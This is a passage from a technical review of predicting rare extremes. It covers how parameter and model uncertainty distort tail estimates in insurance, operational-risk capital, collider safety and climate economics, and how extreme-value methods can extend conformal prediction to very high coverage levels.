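Part of the distortion arises because the fitted tail may end too early. *An Intuitive Curve-Fit Approach to Probability-Preserving Prediction of Extremes* (2014) fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to samples from a tail with no upper end. In about half the samples, the fitted tail had an upper end, and new values easily exceeded the predicted levels. Such a model assigns zero probability to any outcome above its upper end, and multiplying by a factor can't correct that. For maxima with a trend, Jewson put the chance that a new value exceeds the estimated upper end at roughly 5% with 10 observations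 and 0.1% with 200.

### Restoring the intended failure rate

One remedy is to aim for a higher level. In the exponential case, solving the failure formula backwards gives the level that the insurer should enter:

p* = 1 − exp(−n × [(1 − p)^(−1/n) − 1])

An insurer that has 20 past losses to estimate from and wants a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 has to aim for about 1 in 3,800. This raises the capital it needs by only 19%, from 6.91 to 8.25 times the average past loss.

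Gerrard and Tsanakas prefer to change the distribution instead of the level. The insurer averages the exponential distribution over the means that the data leave plausible, which gives a predictive distribution. If S is the sum of the past losses and the prior density for the mean is proportional to 1/mean, the predictive chance of a loss above y is:

(S / (S + y))^n

This distribution has a heavy tail, although the exponential distributions combined in it all have light ones, because far out in the tail nearly all the probability comes from the largest plausible means. The capital at the 99.9% level is again 8.25 times the average loss, so in this case the two remedies give the same number and both restore the failure rate to exactly 0.001. A regulator may still find the predictive version easier to apply, because every company can use the same level regardless of its sample size.

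The exact match depends on the prior. A flat prior sounds just as neutral, but it lowers the failure rate to 0.0007 with 20 losses. For normal losses, the usual prior is proportional to 1/(standard deviation) and also matches the target exactly. No known prior does this for the generalized extreme value distribution. Jewson and colleagues added a flat prior on its shape parameter and came very close to the target with 100 observations, but less close with 25.

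The correction can be large in practice. Jewson and colleagues used 122 years of temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands to estimate how rare the 2018 heatwave was in the climate of 2022. The plug-in version of the extreme value model gave an estimate of once in 90 years, compared with once in 34 years for the predictive version of the same kind of model.

Predictive limits can also be too cautious when an insurer adds risks together. Fröhlich and Weng (2017), in *Parameter uncertainty for integrated risk capital calculations based on normally distributed subrisks*, simulated two independent normal risks of equal size, each with ten past observations. The predictive limit was exactly right for each risk alone, but the 99% limit for their sum covered 99.4% of outcomes, so it failed about 0.6% of the time instead of 1%.

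More data also reduces the error, and companies with similar risks can get it by pooling theirs. If two insurers each have ten exponentially distributed losses and aim for a 0.5% chance of failure, each would fail 1.42% of the time using its own data and 0.91% using the pooled data. But by Gerrard and Tsanakas' formulas, the chance that both fail in the same year stays at about 0.02%, when it would have fallen to 0.008% if their failures were still independent. This is because the two companies now share one estimate, and when it is too low, both hold too little capital.

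### Three quantities that people confuse

The claim that plug-in estimates understate the risk of rare events can mean several things, and not all of them are true. Jewson and colleagues use the example of a government that manages 1,000 flood defences. Suppose the sites are independent, yearly flood heights at each site follow an exponential distribution, and engineers have 20 years of data for each.

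If the government builds every wall to the estimated 1-in-1,000 height, it expects one failure a year but will get 2.65 on average, based on the failure rate Gerrard and Tsanakas calculated. This happens even though the average estimated height is exactly right.

Now suppose the walls already exist, each with a true failure chance of 0.001, and the engineers estimate this chance at each site. The median estimate is 0.00089, and 53% of the estimates are below the truth. But the mean estimate is 0.00187, nearly twice the truth, because the high estimates raise the mean much more than the low ones lower it. An engineer who estimates the average flood height 20% too low will report a failure chance of 1 in 5,600, while one who estimates it 20% too high will report 1 in 320.

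The mean is too high only in the tail. For true chances above about 14%, it is slightly too low.

A predictive distribution changes all three quantities:

| Quantity, where the correct value is 0.001 | Plug-in | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| How often floods pass a wall built to the estimated height | 0.0026 | 0.0010 |
| Median estimate of the failure chance of an existing wall | 0.0009 | 0.0024 |
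| Mean estimate of the failure chance of an existing wall | 0.0019 | 0.0038 |

Every method in the table gets something wrong. The predictive distribution corrects the failure rate of new walls, but it overstates the risk of existing walls whose true chance of failure is 0.001. Jewson and colleagues argue that the failure rate is the better test. We can compare it with actual failures, whereas measuring the bias of an estimated probability requires the true probability, which is known only in a simulation.

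That argument is convincing for anyone who has to set a limit. It is less clearly convincing for existing walls, but there the table is somewhat unfair to the predictive method, because it includes only walls whose true chance of failure is 0.001. Real walls have different true chances. If the average flood height varied very widely between sites, walls with a predictive estimate of 0.001 would fail at about that rate, because some of them would be much more dangerous than their data suggest.

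### Capital for operational losses

Banks hold capital against operational losses such as fraud and system failures. Under the Basel II rules, many set it at the 99.9% quantile of their total annual loss, often estimated from only a few dozen recorded losses.

Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty*, simulated four years of log-normal losses and kept only the 62 above a reporting threshold. The estimated 99.9% quantile of the annual total was about 18,000 when the fitted parameters were treated as true, and about 51,000 when parameter uncertainty was included. The true parameters are known, so these estimates can be checked. In a very bad year, one huge loss usually makes up nearly all of the total, and a calculation on that basis puts the true quantile at about 50,000. Ignoring parameter uncertainty therefore gave only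 about a third of the capital the bank needed. The estimate that included it came so close to the true value partly by luck.

Some analysts ignore the losses missing below the threshold and fit a log-normal distribution that starts there, which can understate the risk. On the same data, this simplified model seemed cautious because its plug-in quantile was 22,000, compared with 18,000 for the proper model. But its fitting errors were smaller, so including them raised its quantile only to 32,000, while the proper model's rose to 51,000.

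Shevchenko (2008), in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, followed one simulated bank for longer, with about ten losses a year. The true 99.9% quantile was about 4,900:

| Years of data | Losses | Plug-in quantile | Predictive quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 101 | 2,400 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 204 | 3,100 | 3,800 |
| 40 | 391 | 3,700 | 4,100 |
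| 400 | 4,003 | 4,900 | 4,900 |

This bank had mild early losses, and after five years even the predictive quantile was less than half the true one. A predictive distribution restores the failure rate on average over many histories, but a bank can't use it to tell whether its own history was lucky. Over 100 simulated histories, the average gap between the two estimates was still about 10% of the true quantile after 40 years.

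The predictive limit can also be far too high. In a simulated example from *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009), it was 1,805 when the true quantile was 824. Leaving out part of the data raised it to 2,367. In the exponential case with 20 losses, about three quarters of companies that use the predictive limit hold more capital than they would if they knew the true mean. Their extra capital makes up for the shortfall at the remaining quarter, which hold too little.

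## How should doubt about the model itself enter a very small probability?

A predictive distribution accounts for error in a model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong kind of model. A risk analysis can also rest on a mistaken theory, leave out a process or contain an arithmetic error. When the calculated probability is very small, the chance of such a flaw can matter more than the calculated value.

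### One in a billion, if the analysis is right

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated its probability given that the analysis is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a careful analysis puts a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and if it does, the disaster has a probability of one in a thousand. Then:

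P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller calculated figure would hardly change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on collider safety. With the same doubts about the analysis, that figure would also become one in a million.

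Ord and colleagues base their one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw partly on retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is only a rough guide, since most biomedical papers are not risk analyses and many errors never lead to a retraction. But serious errors do happen in high-stakes physics. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

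Doubt about the model raises a tiny probability and lowers one very close to 100%, because almost every other value lies in that direction. If the analysis had given 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw could at most lower the total to 9.99% or raise it to 10.09%.

### The number nobody has

The weak point is the probability of disaster if the analysis is flawed. The result depends on it almost entirely:

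| Probability of disaster if flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues say that we usually have very little idea how probable the event is if the analysis is flawed. A flaw may change the answer by a factor of two, or the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. A natural starting point is the probability one would have given before reading the analysis, but for an unprecedented event, people commission the analysis because they have no such figure.

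Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York was that it might create "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact. Because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, a safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's 30 or so steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

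After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected upper bound on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater. This is only one case, though, and the corrected argument could be wrong too.

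For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires a probability of disaster below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say nobody had justified such a low value. They didn't show that the true value was higher, and they concluded that the collider needed more analysis, not that it was too dangerous to run.

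Having several arguments for a small probability helps if they can fail independently. The LHC's safety analysis gave three reasons not to worry about black holes. First, any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, known physics suggests that they couldn't shed their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done any damage they could. Third, if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that we still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that both rest on the same mistake, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000. Shared bias limits an ensemble of networks in the same way.

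A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that when no plausible mechanism links the pencil to a catastrophe, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel.

### From a normal tail to a power law

Even without a specific flaw in the model, it can be hard to tell how far the tail extends. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) examined how expected loss changes when people have to learn the scale of outcomes from limited data.

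In the simplest version, an outcome y is normal with mean 0 and an unknown standard deviation s. There are n past observations, and v is the average of their squares. For a given s, the density at y is proportional to (1/s) × exp(−y²/2s²). With the usual prior of 1/s, the data give each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−n−1) × exp(−nv/2s²). The predictive density multiplies these two and adds up over all s:

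∫ s^(−n−2) × exp(−(nv + y²)/2s²) ds ∝ (nv + y²)^(−(n+1)/2)

Substituting s = u × √(nv + y²) takes y out of the exponential and gives the right-hand side, which is a t distribution with n degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, its density falls as a power of y instead of as exp(−y²/2s²). Weitzman also allows other priors of the form 1/s^k, which change the power but still give a power-law tail.

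The two distributions look alike near the centre. With 20 observations and v = 1, the chances of an outcome beyond various distances on one side are:

| Distance from the mean | Standard deviation known to be 1 | Standard deviation learned from 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 280 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 600 million |

Now let y be the logarithm of future consumption. Economists often assume that the value of one extra unit of consumption is proportional to consumption^(−a), where a measures risk aversion and they often set it at about 2. The value is then proportional to exp(−2y), which grows exponentially as y falls. Its average is finite if y has a normal distribution. Under the t distribution, the probability of very low y shrinks only as a power law, more slowly than the value grows, so the average is infinite no matter how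 many observations there are.

Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. He applies it to climate change on the grounds that we can't learn enough about extreme warming from past data. His illustrative figures were a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, which he describes as crude and not based on hard science.

The infinity comes from levels of consumption at which nobody could be alive. In the example with 20 observations and a = 2, the product of density and value shrinks as y falls from −2.5 to −8, then grows without limit as y falls further. At y = −8, consumption is about 1/3,000 of its central level.

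### Does the infinity matter?

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agrees that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects that the utility function is unrealistic near zero consumption. That function implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a hit, even at 1 in 10^1,000,000. Pindyck similarly argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper bound, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify spending more than a fat-tailed one.

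Weitzman had already put a floor under consumption in the original article, and replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the infinity is easy to remove but leaves behind a number that depends on where one puts the floor. The same example can show how much. If the standard deviation is known, the average value of an extra unit is 7.4 times its value at the central level. When the standard deviation is learned, the average depends on the floor:

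| Lowest possible consumption, relative to the central level | Average value of an extra unit |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12 |
| 1/1,000 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 35 |
| 1 in a billion | about 5,300 |

Weitzman is right that the answer depends on the floor, but with 20 observations the floor hardly matters until it is far below anything people could survive. Learning the scale from data still raises the figure by 60% or more, which is a good reason to include the uncertainty but not to give up on the calculation. With fewer observations, the floor would start to matter at a higher level.

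Nordhaus also looked for evidence on the tail, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The chance that output falls to 1/x of its starting level or less was roughly proportional to x^(−4.2). For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4. Nordhaus concludes that the tail is too thin for the theorem, because an exponent of 3 would require a risk aversion of at least 4. That requirement seems too high by one, because the paper's condition uses the exponent of the density, while the estimates are for the probability of exceeding a level. A risk aversion of 3 would be enough. For the deepest collapses, the required risk aversion would then be about 2.4, only slightly above the usual value of 2. The estimate of 2.4 is also very uncertain, and its most extreme data all come from Liberia. National collapses may also be a poor guide to a global one,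 since a country in trouble can get help from outside.

Another objection is that physics may limit the warming. Nordhaus uses Antarctic ice cores to argue for an upper bound of about 12 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out the infinite result. Weitzman answers this kind of argument by saying that even if the temperature has a limit, we don't know how much damage such temperatures would do.

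The most important objection for decisions is probably that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they would be equally bad under every policy and would not affect the choice between them. A large expected loss justifies spending only to the extent that the spending reduces it.

### When uncertainty makes survival more likely

In reliability engineering, accounting for uncertainty can lower the estimated risk, whereas in most of the cases so far it raised it. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, consider a safety system, such as the shutdown software of a reactor, with a fixed but unknown probability q of failing each time it is needed. Its chance of surviving t demands is (1 − q)^t. This function is convex: as q increases, it falls steeply at first and then levels off. Its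 average over the possible values of q is therefore at least as high as its value at the average q, so using the average q never overstates the chance of survival.

Suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, so that its average is 0.001. Over 1,000 demands:

using the average: 0.999^1000 = 37%

using both values: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.998^1000 = 57%

The expected number of failures is one in both calculations. But in the second, the failures are concentrated in the bad systems, which often fail more than once. If a failure is catastrophic, only the first one matters. Strigini and Wright give a more extreme example. A system with q known to be 1 in 10,000 has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. A system that has a 1% chance of always failing and otherwise never fails has a 99% chance of surviving them, although its average q is 100 times higher.

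An expert who is right about the average q but too sure of it will underestimate the system's chance of survival, which is the opposite of the usual worry about narrow intervals. Strigini and Wright therefore warn that asking experts for wider ranges can lead to optimistic predictions, even though it sounds cautious.

The result holds only if the average is right, and it doesn't extend to every system. Suppose a plant has two copies of a safety device and is in danger only if both fail. The copies fail independently for any given q, but they share one unknown q, again either 0 or 0.002. Squaring the average q gives a chance of 0.001², or 1 in a million per demand, that both fail. The true chance is ½ × 0.002², or 2 in a million, so uncertainty about q doubles the risk.

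### The next demand and the next million

The reliability result and Ord and colleagues' argument can both apply to the same system, though they may seem to conflict. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of failure at one in a billion per demand, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is flawed and the true figure is one in a thousand. The correct probability of failure on the next demand is then the weighted average, about one in a million.

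If that average were the true value, the chance of at least one failure in a million demands would be 63%. The actual chance is about 0.2%. Half of this comes from the one-in-a-billion risk on each demand, and the other half from the chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case a failure is almost certain. Doubt about the analysis therefore only doubles the risk over the system's lifetime, even though it multiplies the risk on the next demand by a thousand.

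The average, with doubt about the analysis included, is the right number for deciding whether to run a single dangerous experiment and for estimating how many failures to expect when operation continues after each one. Using it to estimate a single system's chance of a lifetime without failure is safe but can be far too pessimistic. Weitzman's theorem concerns the expected size of a loss, and it matters when the harm could grow faster than its probability shrinks. In that case, more data of the usual kind won't settle the answer, and the analyst has to use other knowledge to justify a limit on the harm.

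## Can held-out data restore coverage, and how far into the tail?

A forecaster can measure how much too narrow a model's intervals are, without knowing why, by checking them on cases that weren't used to fit the model. Split conformal prediction uses this measurement to correct the intervals. It works with any model, and at ordinary levels such as 90% it guarantees coverage even if the model is badly wrong. The guarantee doesn't extend far into the tail, where the forecaster has to assume something about the tail's shape.

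### The procedure

For a one-sided upper limit with a nominal miss rate of α, there are four steps:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Apply it to *n* other cases, the calibration set. Score each case by subtracting the model's limit from the outcome, so that a positive score is a miss.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k*, where *k* is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
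4. Add that score to the model's limit for every new case.

Suppose a model gives 90% upper limits for tomorrow's river level. On ten held-out days its scores, in centimetres, are −62, −48, −40, −33, −21, −15, −9, −2, 4 and 13. (n + 1) × (1 − α) is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to *k* = 10. The tenth score is 13, so the forecaster raises all future limits by 13 cm. If that score had been negative, the forecaster would have lowered them.

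For a two-sided interval, the usual score is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, counted as negative if it falls inside. Both limits then move by the same amount. This takes less computation than the leave-one-out correction for quantile regression, but it uses up data that could have helped fit the model.

### Why the guarantee holds

Tomorrow's score will be the eleventh. If the eleven days are in random order and no two scores are equal, tomorrow's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11. The corrected limit fails only if tomorrow's score is the largest, so its coverage is 10/11, or about 91%.

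The general case works in the same way. The new score is at or below the *k*th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is *k* or lower. Therefore:

coverage = k / (n + 1)

Because of the rounding, coverage without ties is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage.

The proof requires only that the n + 1 cases be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. It needs no assumptions about the model, the features or the noise. Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one population but fails for daily data from a river whose behaviour is changing.

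The 1 in n + 1 matters most in small calibration sets. Raising the river limits by 4 cm would cover nine of the ten held-out days, or 90%, but the chance of covering a new day would be only 9/11, or 82%. Choosing the 4 cm to fit those ten days is mild overfitting, and the extra 1 accounts for it.

### Three averages inside the guarantee

The guarantee is marginal, so coverage can still be poor for some kinds of cases, as in the earlier two-group example. In *Conditional Coverage Estimation for High-Quality Prediction Intervals*, Huang, Lam and Zhang describe an outcome that is always 0 for 95% of inputs and random between 0 and 1 for the rest. The narrowest interval with 95% coverage is the single point 0, which is always wrong for the remaining 5%. A calibration set would show coverage of about 95%, so the conformal correction would change little.

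Without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee the right coverage for every input, except a useless one like the earlier rule that returns the whole number line nine times out of ten. If the input varies continuously, no calibration case has exactly the same input as the new one, so the data would look the same whatever the distribution of outcomes at that input. Pasche and colleagues note that in practice conditional coverage depends on the accuracy of the underlying quantile model.

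A two-sided guarantee also limits only the combined miss rate of the two tails. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation using strongly skewed data. Standard 90% conformal intervals, symmetric around the forecast, had almost exactly the right total coverage. But outcomes fell below the lower limit 9.5% of the time, rather than the 5% one might expect, and almost never rose above the upper limit. Someone using the lower limit as a value at risk would have seen nearly twice as many breaches as planned.

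The remedy is to calibrate each limit separately with its own scores. In the same simulation, this reduced the misses to 4.8% below and 4.1% above, and made the intervals about 15% wider. Negative scores should be kept. When Cuonzo and Deliu replaced them with zero, as some versions of the method do, an overly cautious upper limit could not come down, and the intervals were 47% wider than the standard ones.

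The third average is over calibration sets, because in the rank argument the calibration set is random. A forecaster has only one, and its coverage may be above or below the target. If scores have no ties, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1) × α rounded down. With 1,000 cases and a 99% level, l is 10. The miss rate then averages 1% with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, and for 90% of calibration sets it lies between 0.54% and 1.56%. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 99% coverage.

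The relative spread of the miss rate is roughly 1/√l, where l is the number of calibration scores in the tail, not the total. The same 1,000 cases would determine the miss rate to within about a tenth of its value at the 90% level, compared with a third at 99%. A forecaster who wants more confidence in a particular limit can set it at the fifth-largest of the 1,000 scores instead of the tenth-largest. This gives a 97% chance that coverage is at least 99%, but it makes the limit more conservative, with an average miss rate of 0.5%.

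### The largest score is the last one

On the river, a 95% limit would require position 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11, but there are only ten scores. The convention is to make the limit infinite. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1), so each level needs a minimum number of calibration cases:

| Nominal level | Fewest calibration cases | As daily data |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 9 days |
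| 99% | 99 | 14 weeks |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2.7 years |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 27 years |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 2,700 years |

With 500 calibration cases, the guarantee allows a finite limit only at levels up to 500/501, or 99.8%, so a 99.9% limit would be infinite.

Even the minimum number of calibration cases gives an unreliable limit, because the limit then depends entirely on the largest score. With 999 cases and a 99.9% level, the true miss rate is above 0.1% for 37% of calibration sets and at least 0.3% for 5% of them.

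A more elaborate rule, such as adding a safety margin to the largest score, can't guarantee a lower miss rate. With 500 calibration cases, the new score has a 1 in 501 chance of being the largest, whatever the distribution. If the tail is heavy enough, a new record will usually exceed the old one by more than any margin calculated from the earlier scores. The forecaster can guarantee a lower miss rate only by assuming that the tail isn't that heavy.

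### The generalized Pareto distribution

The usual assumption comes from extreme value theory. For almost all common continuous distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold *u* follow nearly the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(value > y, given that it exceeds u) ≈ [1 + shape × (y − u) / scale]^(−1/shape)

The scale sets how large the excesses typically are, and the shape sets how fast the tail thins. A positive shape gives a heavy tail like that of the Pareto losses earlier, where the chance of exceeding y falls roughly in proportion to y^(−1/shape). As the shape goes to zero, the formula becomes exp(−(y − u)/scale), an exponential tail. With a negative shape, the tail ends at u − scale/shape. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved that the approximation becomes exact as the threshold rises toward the upper end of the distribution.

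To get a quantile, suppose that *m* of *n* scores exceed the threshold. The chance of exceeding it is then about m/n, and multiplying this by the formula above gives the chance of exceeding y. Setting the product equal to α and solving for y gives:

limit = u + (scale/shape) × [(m / (n × α))^shape − 1]

Nothing in this formula requires α to be above 1/(n + 1), so it gives a finite answer at any level. How good an answer depends mostly on the shape. Suppose 25 of 500 river scores exceed a threshold of 20 cm, and the estimated scale is 10 cm. The correction would be:

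| Estimated shape | Correction at 99.9% | Correction at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 47 cm | 56 cm |
| 0 | 59 cm | 82 cm |
| 0.2 | 79 cm | 143 cm |
| 0.4 | 115 cm | 295 cm |

Twenty-five values are weak evidence of which row is right. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) gives a large-sample formula for the standard error of the estimated shape, which is (1 + shape)/√m for m values from independent data. If the true shape is 0.2, the standard error with 25 values is 0.24, so an estimate of 0 or 0.4 would not be unusual.

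A lower threshold would bring in more values and reduce this error, but it would also include values from the body of the distribution, where the generalized Pareto formula may fit badly. In theory, *m* should grow with the sample while m/n shrinks to zero, but this doesn't settle the choice for any real dataset. A low threshold can greatly reduce coverage. Carl and colleagues simulated series of 4,000 values and calculated 95% intervals for the shape of the tail. When they fitted the tail to the largest 100 values, the intervals contained the true shape 93% of the time, but when they used the largest 400, this fell to 57%. Coverage for a far quantile fell less, from 93% to 89%.

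### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues combine the two ideas. They score the calibration cases as usual, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest scores, and use it to extend the correction beyond the data. The simplest version adds the estimated quantile of the scores to the model's limit. This plug-in estimate can be too low because, as covered earlier, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, and the fitted tail is only an approximation.

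Their recommended version replaces the estimate with the upper end of a confidence interval. Let q be the true quantile that scores exceed with probability α₁, and let U be the upper end of an interval that contains q with probability at least 1 − α₂. The new score is at or below q with probability 1 − α₁, and U is at or above q with probability at least 1 − α₂. The new case is independent of the calibration set, so both happen together with probability at least:

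(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂)

If U is at or above the true quantile and the new score is at or below that quantile, the new score is at or below U. The forecaster only has to choose α₁ and α₂ so that (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) is at least 1 − α. For a 99.9% limit, an equal split makes α₁ and α₂ about 0.0005 each, so U is the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile.

The proof is simple because it ignores all the cases in which the score exceeds q but not U. U is usually far above q, so the limit can be much higher than necessary, as the earlier insurance example shows. With 20 exponentially distributed losses, a limit of 8.25 times their average had a miss rate of exactly 0.1%. The confidence-interval recipe, using a one-sided interval for the same exponential model, gives a limit of about 18 times the average, with a miss rate of about 3 in a million. An analyst who knows the form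 of the tail would do much better with a predictive distribution. The recipe makes more sense when the shape is unknown and no exact correction exists.

Pasche and colleagues tested it on simulated data with ten features and heavy-tailed noise, using 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and target coverage levels from 99.9% to 99.999%. Standard conformal limits were infinite in most of these settings. The plug-in version gave finite limits, but with small calibration sets they covered too little at the highest levels, even when the method started from the true quantiles.

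The recommended interval uses the profile likelihood and includes every value of the quantile implied by some tail that fits reasonably well. It reached the target coverage on average in every setting when it started from the true quantiles. When it started from a neural network's limits, it fell slightly short in one setting, at the 99.999% level with 10,000 cases. It also restored coverage for a badly misspecified linear model, whose own limits severely under-covered. With light-tailed noise, the interval was always wider than necessary.

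The calculation can break down when the extrapolation is extreme. At 99.999% with 1,000 calibration cases, only 50 scores lay above the threshold, and the profile likelihood had numerical problems in 85% of the runs. With about 3,160 cases, it had problems in at most 2%. For such failures, the authors suggest a bootstrap interval, computed by refitting the tail to resampled scores. This interval always gave a finite limit but sometimes covered slightly too little.

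### Thirty-eight years of the Aare

The same authors forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern from upstream flow and rainfall over the previous ten days. They fitted several models to data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years for calibration and tested the limits on the following 38 years.

The models' own limits usually covered too little. The standard conformal correction worked at the two lowest levels, made coverage worse at the moderately extreme ones, and gave infinite limits at the two highest. The extreme conformal correction gave finite limits and met the coverage target at every level for every model. At 99.9%, its limits were not much higher than the standard conformal ones, and in some parts of the year they were lower.

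The results at moderate levels are good evidence because they involve many expected misses. At 99.99%, a perfect limit would average 1.4 misses in 38 years. A limit that failed twice as often as it should would still have at most one miss about 23% of the time, assuming independent days, so a pass at that level is weak evidence. The test also excludes the years after 1999 because of a major shift in the data, so it can't show how well the limits would have worked during that shift.

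Besides exchangeability, these limits require the forecaster to assume that the scores above the threshold closely follow the generalized Pareto distribution, that they continue to do so beyond the largest score on record, and that the confidence interval has its stated coverage. The forecaster can find evidence against the first of these three assumptions in the calibration data, but can never use those data to confirm the second.

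### When extremes come in clusters

River floods, heatwaves and market crashes tend to last more than a day, so 50 extreme days may come from only a handful of separate events. An analysis that treats the days as independent will understate the uncertainty in its tail estimates.

One of the series simulated by Carl and colleagues makes the size of the error easy to calculate. Each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus very heavy-tailed noise. When a large shock pushes the series above a high level, the chance that it is still above that level is 0.8 one step later, 0.64 after two steps, and so on. Compared with independent data, the variance of the estimated shape is larger by a factor of:

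1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 9

Assuming independence therefore makes intervals a third as wide as they should be, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true shape only 49% of the time. In the simulations, Bayesian intervals computed this way contained it between 49% and 56% of the time, and longer series didn't raise coverage.

Carl and colleagues correct this by estimating the extra variance from how the extremes cluster in blocks of time, then widening the posterior around the best estimate to match. For series of 1,000 values, they used the largest 50 to estimate the 99.9% quantile. The 95% intervals contained the true quantile 45% of the time without the correction and 83% with it. A non-Bayesian interval that also allowed for clustering contained it 51% of the time, perhaps because the interval was symmetric around the estimate, while the uncertainty about a far quantile is mostly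 on the upper side. With 4,000 values and the largest 400, the corrected intervals for a more extreme quantile had 92% coverage.

They also applied the method to Zurich's electricity demand, estimating the level that demand has a 1 in 3,650 chance of exceeding on any given day, or once in ten years. Over 2,060 test days, demand exceeded the middle estimate twice. The expected number was 0.6, but the difference could easily be luck. Demand exceeded the lower end of the 95% interval six times and never exceeded the upper end. These intervals describe uncertainty about the level and are not prediction intervals for demand, so a planner who wants a limit that demand will rarely exceed should still use something above the middle estimate.

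### Weights for changing conditions

If new cases differ from the calibration cases, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration score a weight between 0 and 1 according to how closely that case resembles the new one, and takes a weighted quantile. The new case counts as one more score, with weight 1 and an infinite value. A finite limit is therefore possible only up to a level of:

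sum of the weights / (sum of the weights + 1)

Suppose the weights of 1,000 past days add up to 50 because few of them were as hot as tomorrow will be. The highest level with a finite limit is then 50/51, or about 98%. This is how the reweighting method in Lawal and colleagues' engineering tests could give no interval for most of the severely shifted cases.

For the river Aare, Pasche and colleagues gave the highest weight to days from the same part of the year and almost none to days half a year away. If the highest weight is 1, the average is about one half, and the weights for five years of daily data add up to about 913. That is below the 999 needed for a 99.9% limit, and the standard weighted limits were indeed infinite with up to five years of calibration data. The extreme version fits the tail with the same weights, so it still gives a finite limit, but one based on fewer relevant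 extremes.

Weights help only if the forecaster knows which past cases are relevant. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, instead reacts to its own misses. After each outcome, it changes the miss rate it aims for:

new rate = old rate + step × (target − miss), where miss is 1 or 0

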